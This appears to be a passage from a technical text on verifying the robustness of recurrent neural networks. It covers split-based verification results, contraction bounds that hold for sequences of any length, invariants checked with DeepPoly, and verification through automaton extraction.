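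For ReLU networks with 16 to 64 neurons, given CIFAR-10 images as sequences, splitting verified 89 of 140 cases that had failed without it when the sequences had 8 steps, but only 47 of 150 when they had 32. For small LSTMs on MNIST, it verified 112 of 176 such cases with two steps and 42 of 200 with seven. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence gets longer. Each success is a modest gain, since it shows only that the certified radius grows by at least 0.001.

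### Sequences of unbounded length

A proof about an unrolled network covers only one sequence length. A verifier can repeat the analysis for every length up to a limit, as Hamelbeck and Schiffer do for lengths up to 100, but no finite number of unrollings covers a monitor or controller that runs indefinitely. The usual input region also fixes the number of items in the sequence, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that insert or delete a word.

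One way around the limit is to make the network forget. Suppose φ never has a slope above 1, as with tanh and ReLU, and W_h can't stretch any vector by more than a factor w < 1. If two input sequences differ by at most δ at each step, their hidden states differ by at most

wᵗ·‖h₀ − h₀′‖ + ‖Wₓ‖δ/(1 − w)

after t steps. The second term doesn't depend on t, so the bound holds for any length. Hamelbeck and Schiffer train their networks to satisfy w < 1 and note that in an unstable network, where small perturbations keep growing, no bound independent of the length exists. The condition has a price, because the network can't retain much for long. With w = 0.9, at most 0.5% of a difference in the hidden state survives 50 steps.

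Another approach is to find an *invariant*, a set of hidden states that contains the starting state and that the network can't leave on any allowed input. A proof then needs to analyse only one step. In the small example with w = 0.5, if s is between 0 and 0.85, DeepPoly bounds the next s by 0.838, so s stays below 0.85 for sequences of every length. With w = 1, a DeepPoly step always returns a larger bound than the one it started from, so DeepPoly can't confirm any upper limit on s. An exact analysis can, because it shows that if s is at most 1, the next s is also at most 1.

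Jacoby, Barrett and Katz introduced a method in 2020 that searches for such invariants automatically, but Ryou and colleagues point out that it works for plain RNNs and not for LSTMs. Each entry of an LSTM's hidden state is a sigmoid times a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1. This invariant holds without any search, but it is usually far too loose to prove robustness.

Other researchers extract a finite automaton from the network and verify the automaton instead. An automaton can process sequences of any length, but the result applies to the network only if the two agree. Ryou and colleagues note that one such method, by Khmelnitsky and colleagues, establishes this agreement statistically, so its guarantee is probabilistic.
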